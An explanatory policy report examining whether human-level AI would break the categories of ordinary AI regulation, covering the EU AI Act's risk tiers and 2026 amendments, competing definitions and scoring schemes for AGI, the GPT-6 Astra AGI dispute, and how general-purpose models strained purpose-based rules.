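# Would human-level AI break the categories of ordinary AI regulation?

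## The claim, and the rules it is about

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) sort systems by what people use them for, who supplies them and how much harm a given use can do. Under such laws, the maker of a program that helps employers decide whom to hire has many more duties than the maker of one that forecasts the weather. Both programs are narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a small family of tasks. Human-level AI would match people across a broad range of cognitive work, although researchers disagree about which people and which work should count.

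Some hold that human-level AI would differ in kind from narrow AI, and that its consequences would be too large for the categories in existing law, so it needs its own rules. Their opponents reply that a system's abilities alone do not determine its consequences, that legislators can adapt the categories, or that no usable line separates human-level AI from narrow AI. In this report, "ordinary AI regulation" means the rules in dispute, which attach duties to a system's use, to its supplier or user, and to its release on a market. They also rest on the assumption that people can supervise the system and correct its mistakes.

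The claim breaks down into four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. There is such a thing as human-level AI.
2. Human-level AI would necessarily have extreme consequences.
3. The categories of existing law cannot handle those consequences.
4. Human-level AI therefore needs separate rules, and separate rules require a line that divides it from narrow AI.

Premise 1 requires only that the phrase refer to something definite enough to regulate, even if nobody has built such a system. In premise 2, "extreme" means society-wide consequences that nobody can easily undo, such as people losing control of the systems that run their economy.

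Premise 4 does not follow from the other three alone. Even if the old categories failed, legislators could rewrite the rules for all AI without drawing a line. Or they could tie new duties to one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, which a system may acquire long before it matches people at everything else. Any line would also have to work as a legal definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's criteria for such a definition: it should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others would add that a developer should be able to tell before release, and ideally before building a model, whether the definition will cover it.

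### Three meanings of "necessarily"

The word "necessarily" in premise 2 can bear three meanings, and it is easy to slide between them.

On the capability reading, extreme consequences follow from what the system can do, whatever anyone does with it. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, while power is what its surroundings let it change in the world. A human-level system on a sealed computer, which one researcher consults about chess, has plenty of capability but hardly any power. A single case like this refutes the capability reading, unless its defender can show that no computer could keep such a system contained.

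The foreseeable-use reading includes what people would do with the system. Owners would copy it thousands of times, connect it to bank accounts and laboratories, and run it without pause because their competitors do. The sealed computer is not an objection to this reading, since hardly anyone would pay to build such a system and then lock it away. But if the harm comes through use, rules on use might stop it, and those rules are a large part of ordinary regulation. A defender has to show separately that they would fail, so the argument now depends mostly on premise 3.

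On the likelihood reading, extreme consequences are probable but not certain, or perhaps improbable but grave enough to worry about. This version is the easiest to believe, but it is the least useful for arguing that human-level AI differs in kind, because regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have dealt with small chances of grave harm for decades.

### Stretched, patched and broken

In law, a category is a class, such as "high-risk use", "provider" or "product", that determines which duties apply. New technology strains categories to different degrees, and premise 3 requires the most severe strain.

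A category stretches when interpretation alone can make it fit a new case. In *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company* (1880), an English court had to decide whether a telephone was a "telegraph" under the Telegraph Acts of the 1860s, which gave the Post Office a monopoly. Parliament had passed the Acts before Alexander Graham Bell patented his telephone, but the judges held that "telegraph" included telephones, so the monopoly covered them.

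When reinterpreting a category isn't enough, lawmakers can amend it, but amendments can keep a category in use after it has stopped doing much good. American export controls of the 1990s restricted sales of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips kept getting faster, and according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, while the controls did less and less to keep computing power from adversaries and may have hurt the American industry.

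A category breaks when lawmakers have to replace it because neither interpretation nor amendment can make it work. The nearest case in the review comes from American laws on drones and self-driving cars in the early 2010s. The legal scholar Ryan Calo found that their definitions covered too much or too little, and legislators repealed some of the laws. This breakage was modest, because the drafters had described the technology badly and a better description was possible.

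The review calls the underlying fault "governance misspecification". A rule often relies on a proxy, a measurable or easily stated property that stands in for the one the lawmaker cares about, and one can be present without the other. The drafters of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and they banned placing them "in orbit". Soviet engineers then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. All of these are failures of wording or measurement. None involves a technology whose consequences no category could have handled, which is the situation premise 3 describes, so the older record supports the claim less than its supporters might hope.

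### How the EU's AI Act sorts systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a detailed example of ordinary AI regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's text with each addition and deletion marked.

Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under the provider's own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. Much depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

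The Act bans ten practices outright, including scraping the internet for faces to fill a recognition database and scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that get them treated worse in unrelated parts of life.

High-risk systems are lawful but carry heavy duties, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Others have an intended use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

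Transparency duties can apply in addition to these or on their own. People must be told that they are dealing with a machine, providers must mark synthetic images, sound and text in a form that software can detect, and deployers must disclose deep fakes. The provider of a system outside all these classes, such as one that forecasts the weather, has few duties under the Act beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI.

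The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can competently do many distinct tasks. Its duties apply to the model itself, before anyone has decided how to use it. The provider must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, mitigate those risks, report incidents and ensure cybersecurity. A model falls into this higher tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds a set amount.

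The comparison is therefore with other models, and none of these classes depends on whether a system has reached human level. If a company released a human-level model in the EU, the model would fall into the systemic-risk tier, and each use of it would be checked separately against the remaining classes. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so someone who holds only the likelihood reading of premise 2 can object only to how much the top tier demands, not to the basic measure.

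The 2026 amendments kept this scheme. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were late, and neither reason concerns the categories. Other changes did patch the categories. Legislators narrowed the definition of "safety component" because the old one was unclear and risked drawing too many systems into the high-risk class. They also added two bans, in force since 2 December 2026, one on systems that produce sexual imagery of real people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans are not limited to systems intended for these purposes. They also cover any system whose design or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, unless its provider has put adequate safeguards in place.

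The European Commission can add new high-risk uses on its own authority unless Parliament or the Council objects, but only within the eight listed areas. Adding a ninth area would take new legislation.

### A program that ranks job applications

Suppose a software company sells an employer a program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The program infers recommendations from the data it receives, so it counts as an AI system under the Act. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

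The program does nothing on the banned list. A version that claimed to read applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews would probably violate the Act, which prohibits inferring emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act's list of high-risk systems, in Annex III, includes those that "analyse and filter job applications" and evaluate candidates, so it covers the ranking program. The Act exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk. A tool that converted every CV to the same layout might qualify. The ranking program cannot, because it profiles people, meaning it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate them, and a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

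The software company must now manage risks over the program's whole life, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs. It must design the program so that a person can interpret and override the output and stop the program. The company then checks its own compliance, since the Act doesn't require an outside inspector for hiring tools. It signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark that signals conformity with EU rules, and registers the program in an EU database.

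The employer must follow the program's instructions, assign competent people with real authority to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used on them. If the employer has reason to think the program endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities. A city council hiring staff must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it starts using the program, though most private employers don't have to. A rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority and obtain an explanation of the decision, under two articles summarised in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

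If the program talks with applicants, they must know it is a machine. If the software company built the program on someone else's general-purpose model, that model's provider must give the company documentation on what the model can and cannot do.

The high-risk duties in this example do not apply until 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the original text provided, according to the list of changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A program already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

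Every step here depends on the program's purpose, which is always clear because the company built it for one thing. If the employer instead uses a general chatbot to rank the same CVs, it changes the chatbot's purpose and so becomes a provider, with all the provider's duties, for a system whose training data it has never seen. The chatbot's maker does not have to give the employer its documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

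### The official view in 2016

The White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. In it, the council considered whether general AI called for different policies and concluded that the question could wait. It described general AI as a notional future system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

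Part of the Council's case was that general AI was at least decades off, a view it shared with private-sector experts of the day. It saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and the covering letter called general AI very unlikely within twenty years. One reason, given in a footnote, was that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could generalise one solution into broad intelligence.

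The other part was about policy. The Council held that fears of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should have "little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near-to-medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said government would best prepare for remote risks by dealing with present ones, such as security, privacy and safety, and by funding research on the remote ones. For products that contained AI, officials should start from the existing rules and ask whether those already covered the risk or needed adapting.

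As of December 2026, single models write software, translate and prove new theorems without a separate method for each task, so the argument from the chasm has lost its basis. The argument about policy covered only the near-to-medium term, and ten years of that term have passed. Its remaining claim, that the same rules will serve either way, contradicts premise 3 and now needs its own defence.

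## What counts as human-level AI

Premise 1 requires "human-level AI" to be defined precisely enough to regulate, but the phrase doesn't specify which humans a system has to match, at which tasks, how reliably, or with how much help.

A system that drafts employment contracts could outperform almost every adult, because almost no adult has ever drafted one, and still do worse than a good employment lawyer. If one in fifty of its contracts contains a clause that no court would enforce, whether it counts as human-level depends on how often lawyers make the same mistake. If a lawyer has to break the job into steps and check each one, the system is more like a sophisticated template than a second lawyer.

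*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) calls such blanks hidden parameters and argues that they largely determine the verdict. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance, failed under three others, and could not be settled under an economic definition without evidence that AI had replaced workers. One person did all the scoring, so the tally matters less than the fact that the same evidence supported opposite answers.

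*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that even an agreed "representative human" would not help define human-level AI, because people are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. They fail at tasks that machines do easily, such as large sums. On this view, "human-level" expresses only "a sociological comparison". That is a problem for a mathematical theory of intelligence, but less of one for law, which routinely makes such comparisons. In negligence cases, for example, courts compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. But courts make that comparison after the event, and a developer needs to know beforehand which rules apply.

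The time limit on a test can also reverse its result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now old, but anyone designing a test still has to choose a time limit.

Definitions of human-level AI also differ in which tasks they count. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "grease a car, play office politics" and read Shakespeare. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that common definitions then dropped physical tasks. They narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to what a person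 can do at a computer with an internet connection. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites, so anyone who counts housework will put human-level AI much further off than someone who counts only desk work.

### Impact, internals and behaviour

Most of the literature discusses human-level AI under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a 2025 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grouped definitions of AGI by whether they are based on a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled tests. They found a serious flaw in each kind.

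OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by impact, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such systems would matter enormously, but they argue that the definition doesn't describe a property of the system itself. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test of the system can determine. Nobody would know that a system met the definition until it had spread through the economy, which they expect to take decades.

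Other definitions concern how a system works internally, such as whether it understands causes or acquires skills the way people do. Researchers can't observe these properties well, so they use behaviour as a proxy. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Engineers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without working internally as people do. Narayanan and Kapoor care mainly about AI's effects, and expect it to transform society long before it resembles people internally.

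Most definitions rest on behaviour, usually benchmark scores. This is a flaw because developers train for the benchmark and may end up with a system that passes but is not much use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that treats performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science as "human-machine intelligence parity".

Only a definition based on behaviour is a serious candidate for a legal line. Behaviour can be tested before a product's release, and examiners have long known how to limit cramming by keeping the questions secret and changing them. A definition based on impact would take effect too late to govern release, and no inspector could apply one based on internals. A behavioural definition does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument that consequences depend on the power people give a system, which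 bears on premise 2.

### Google DeepMind's grid

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed classifying AI systems on a grid instead of setting a single threshold. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, the range of tasks it does that well.

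| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None required | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
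| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The word "skilled" makes the standard considerably higher. A system's English writing is compared only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English, and by the same logic the contract-drafting system would be compared with people who know how to draft contracts. A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. It doesn't have to perform physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills and ask for help when needed.

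Morris and colleagues put independence on a separate scale, from a tool under a person's full control to an agent that acts by itself. They do this because the owner of a very capable system may still choose to keep it under close control. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, so the same model could count as AGI or not depending on how its owner had set it up.

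They left the hardest parts open. They did not list the tasks or say what share counts as "most", though they expected it to be a very high percentage short of 100. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed graded levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection that the grid has many levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general.

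The grid is still useful for comparing other people's definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing language models were already AGI, a view Morris and colleagues place at level 1. They place the older idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do at level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. "AGI" therefore covered everything from systems slightly better than an unskilled person to systems better than 99% of skilled people. Morris and colleagues also expected fears of human extinction to become relevant mostly at level 4 and above, so someone who defines AGI at level 2 and then attributes level 4 dangers to it is using the term for two different levels of ability.

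DeepMind has since changed its measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition. It proposes giving private, independently audited tasks for each faculty to both the AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty. The paper includes profiles of three hypothetical systems but none of a real one, partly because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition were still missing.

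Adults who finished secondary school and adults who have the relevant skill differ little at holding a conversation but vastly at drafting a contract. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly from DeepMind, define AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level of 2023, which used the median of skilled adults. They recognize that better tools make people more capable and so raise the human standard over time, and they therefore anchor AGI to the people of today. For superintelligence, they imagine a contest against tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they can't win by building a superintelligence first.

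### Ten abilities and a score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". They took their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

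| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has parts with their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction counts for four points, deduction and working out what other people believe for two each, and planning and adaptation for one each. The adaptation test includes sorting cards by an unstated rule, which the subject has to infer from being told "right" or "wrong". Both models scored zero on memory storage, where the tests include summarising the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the system the day before.

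Full marks represent mastery in all ten areas, which is more than most graduates could manage. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left six of the sixteen broad human abilities in one version of the underlying theory out of their definition. All six are physical or sensory, such as touch and smell. They also excluded earnings, because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered a profit of $100 billion as a mark of AGI.

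*A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, still used the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published, but newer models have surpassed at least some of them. GPT-5's zero for adaptation looks dated now that several models come close to full marks on ARC-AGI-3, a much richer test of inferring unstated rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately to expose what they call "capability contortions", in which developers use one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can appear to remember by rereading a huge transcript each time. Separate testing seems right for understanding how a system works, but a regulator has less reason to mind these workarounds. If a model with a good filing system does everything that one with a good memory would do, it can also do the same damage. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including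 its built-in tools, which is closer to what a regulator needs.

Adding up the points has its own problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues point it out themselves: a system could score 90 with no long-term memory at all, and be badly impaired. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, showed how much depends on the arithmetic. He used a family of averages in which a single number, p, controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

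M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the lowest score matters. From nearly the same scores for GPT-5, Fourati got 58 with the ordinary average, 16 with the geometric mean (the limit as p approaches 0), and 0 with the harmonic mean (p = −1). The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati got 16 only by replacing the zero in GPT-5's scores with a tiny positive number, and a smaller number would have lowered the result.

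### One system, three verdicts

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose researchers test an AI system on ten abilities and score each by the percentage of educated adults it beats. A score of 50 means it equals the median adult, and 90 or more counts as "expert level".

| Ability | Percentage of adults beaten |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 99 |
| Reading and writing | 97 |
| Mathematics | 99 |
| Reasoning | 92 |
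| Working memory | 95 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 |
| Accurate recall | 60 |
| Vision | 55 |
| Hearing and speech | 70 |
| Speed | 98 |

Whether the system counts as human-level depends on the test, even when nobody disputes its scores. Its average score is 77.5, well above the median adult, so it passed human level some time ago if the test is average ability. If the test is its weakest ability, it is far below human level, because it beats only 10% of adults there. A third test requires expert level on most tasks. If each ability stands for an equal number of tasks, the system reaches expert level on 60% of them, which is enough if "most" means more than half but not if it means nine in ten.

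Now suppose the developer fixes only the memory, raising that score from 10 to 50. The system's weakest ability now matches the median adult's, so it passes the weakest-ability test, which it had failed badly. But it also beats at least 92% of adults at six of the ten abilities, a combination that hardly any person has. The percentages understate its lead because they can't go above 100, so a system that proves new theorems would score barely higher in mathematics than a very good student.

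An AI with uneven abilities will already exceed humans at some tasks by the time it matches them at the rest, and every real ability profile measured so far has been uneven. A developer could build a system that matched an ordinary adult at everything without exceeding one at anything, but it is hard to see why anyone would pay for it. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models already are.

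Unevenness also means that two systems with the same average performance can need quite different supervision. People have weaknesses too, but they often notice them and compensate. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a coding model that kept failing to set up valid chess positions, although it could have checked them with chess software it had already loaded. It argues that the type of failure matters as well as the number, because experience with people is a poor guide to where such a system will fail next.

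### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide for themselves, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed".

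Brockman also publicised Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test gives a model unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model has to explore, work out how each game behaves and what its goal is, and plan how to reach it. Earlier that year, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

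Astra reached that figure with a particular harness, the software that feeds information to a model and carries out its actions. OpenAI's own harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra scored 62.7%, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. (Some reports give 66%, a figure from a post by François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests.) The scores with both harnesses are large advances. But Burnell and colleagues had warned six months earlier that the intelligence people credit to a model depends on its harness, much as a person seems cleverer with a calculator. A law with a threshold at 80% would have to specify the harness, because the same model would pass the threshold with one and miss it with the other.

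Greg Kamradt of the foundation said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels, which amounted to human-level performance on this test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. These statements are consistent because a model can match people at learning unfamiliar games without having been tested on most of what people do.

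The critics who spoke to Information Age disagreed with Brockman for different reasons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said the test measured fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, a small part of what people can do. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at", and believed it would fail a fair test of AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought AGI had no definition stable enough to test Astra against. She said OpenAI's charter includes a value judgement about which work counts, and its other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools.

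Walsh was in effect judging Astra by its weakest ability, with a child as the standard, while Brockman was impressed by how much valuable work it could do, so both could be right. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and Walsh replied that OpenAI still needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. This commercial interest is a reason to want someone other than the developer to apply the test, though it does not show that Brockman was wrong.

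People still disagree about what counts as human-level AI, despite better benchmark scores. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, three companies had models above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 by November 2026, including a combination of OpenAI models that scored 100%. People had already said AGI had arrived in 2023, with the first widely used chatbots, and in 2025, with OpenAI's o3, which the economist Tyler Cowen said he recognised as AGI when he saw it.

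OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety policy. According to Axios, this means Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI could make that decision without anyone settling whether Astra was AGI.

### A point, a range or several things

Definitions of human-level AI don't share a single scale, so the ranking of systems depends on the definition used. One system can be ahead of another in mathematics and behind it in memory or housework. There is therefore no single point at which a system becomes human-level. DeepMind's grid makes human-level AI look like a range, because the label changes with the comparison group and the share of tasks, but a range also implies a single scale.

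Genewein and colleagues offer the best case for a single scale. They borrow the Legg-Hutter score, which defines intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. They argue that if intelligence lies on one continuum, people can discuss what lies beyond AGI without saying exactly where AGI begins. That is reasonable for their purpose, but they do not use the score literally, and no regulator could test a product on every computable task. The score is also an average, so using it means assuming that strengths make up for weaknesses.

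Premise 1 is therefore true in a modest sense. "Human-level AI" names several different thresholds, most of them blurred. Even the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which specifies more than most, lets different graders reach different totals. A legislator could make any one threshold definite by choosing the people, tasks, reliability and conditions, but couldn't cover all the definitions at once. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI was "simply impossible".

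Anyone defending the claim then has to use the same threshold in the remaining premises. If the threshold is lenient, such as a high average, some present systems may already meet it, and premise 2 becomes a claim about them. If it is strict, such as no ability below the human median, a system that meets it will be far above people in many respects, and its most serious effects may come from those abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack power grids could arrive before or after AGI. If that is the danger, a rule that applies only once a system's weakest ability reaches human level could come too late.

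## How general-purpose models strained rules written for single tasks

Systems far below human level were the first to strain the AI Act's categories. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, often made mistakes in reasoning and could write only rudimentary computer programs. But companies could build hundreds of different products on it, and the Act's drafters had assumed that an AI system has a particular purpose. If generality alone strains the rules, the strain begins below human level, and a defender of premise 3 has to explain what human level would add.

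### Rules for products with a purpose

*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the idea of intended purpose to EU product safety law. For example, geotextiles, which are synthetic fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce the ground, have to meet one European standard if they are sold for roads and another if they are sold for dams. Consumer law relies on purpose too. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised, because it was too tall for the competitions the buyer wanted it for.

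The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 applied the same method to AI. A system's intended purpose helped determine whether it was high-risk. If it was, the purpose also governed how the provider had to test it, how accurate it had to be and how long the provider had to keep its logs. Tests did not have to go beyond what the purpose required, so the provider of a program that sorts CVs might only have to check it for bias against protected groups.

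This suited the AI the Commission had in mind. Boine and Rolnick argue that public debate at the time centred on programs like COMPAS, which American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. COMPAS was mainly a statistical formula with a handful of inputs. Bias in such predictions was one of the few concrete harms in the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, and the proposal kept the White Paper's approach even though GPT-3 had come out in the meantime. Researchers have since reproduced COMPAS's scores with a large language model that wasn't built for that task.

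While the proposal was still under negotiation, Mahler (2022), in *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, asked whether it would matter for AGI, meaning AI with cognitive abilities similar to or beyond those of humans. He observed that the proposal "directly regulates only specific types of narrow AI". An AGI built by machine learning would have met the proposal's definition of AI, which a European Parliament summary had described as "a single future-proof definition of AI". But most of the duties were tied to particular uses, so few would have applied to a machine that could do almost anything until someone put it to a listed use. Mahler thought a superintelligent system could become "a significant power factor in society", but he considered the alarming scenarios so uncertain that regulating existing narrow AI should come first.

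That order of priorities made sense if the choice was between narrow AI and AGI. GPT-3 was neither, yet the gap in the rules that Mahler had identified for a hypothetical machine already applied to it.

### From an exemption to a chapter

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate legislation, first tried exempting general-purpose systems. Slovenia, which then held the presidency, circulated the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) on 29 November. The draft treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so releasing one would trigger no duties. Anyone who then put the system to a definite purpose would become its provider.

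The exemption was consistent with the rest of the draft, but it left compliance to the companies least able to achieve it. In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, warned that a small European firm would have to bring somebody else's model up to the Act's standards, which might be technically impossible. The institute also argued that general-purpose systems have many intended purposes rather than none. If finding signs of skin cancer is one intended purpose and finding potholes is another, an image recognition system that does both has two, and a general-purpose system has many more, along with uses that nobody intended. The institute wanted the makers of such systems to meet the high-risk requirements as far as possible, anticipate misuse and undergo an outside assessment before release.

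By December 2022 the Council had partly changed its mind. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) describes the new position, under which the high-risk rules would apply to general-purpose systems, but only through a later act specifying how. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI went against the logic of the Act's risk-based approach. It had a point, because an approach that grades risk by use cannot grade a system with no particular use. Any duty on such a system has to be based on something other than its use.

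The Council's drafts show that officials had been working on the gap for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers recognised it after the release. ChatGPT probably made the problem harder to leave to a later act. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and adapted by other companies. The duties would apply before anyone had built the model into a product. Boine and Rolnick compared putting such provisions into a text about end uses with fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

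The negotiators then merged the two positions. The compromise in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November, gave every general-purpose model a few duties and added more for models with systemic risk, to be identified at first by training compute and number of business users. The draft justified the higher tier on the grounds that people might not know or understand what such a model would produce when its developer released it. This uncertainty was a new basis for a provider's duties, which had previously depended on what the system was for. National authorities would go on checking AI systems, but a new AI Office inside the Commission would oversee the models.

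The EU's institutions reached political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023 and adopted it the following June. Kutterer (2024), in the subtitle of *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, described the change as one from "high" to "systemic" risk. In effect, the focus of regulation moved from a system's use to the model itself.

### What generality changes

The EU eventually adopted separate rules for general-purpose models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) write in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that many American bills still treat AI as one thing. A New Mexico bill, for example, would have required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit score but not for a chatbot trained on billions of documents. Wang and colleagues find four differences between the two kinds of AI that matter for law: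 general-purpose models are a poor target for regulation, they are hard to evaluate, they raise new legal concerns, and many companies help make each product.

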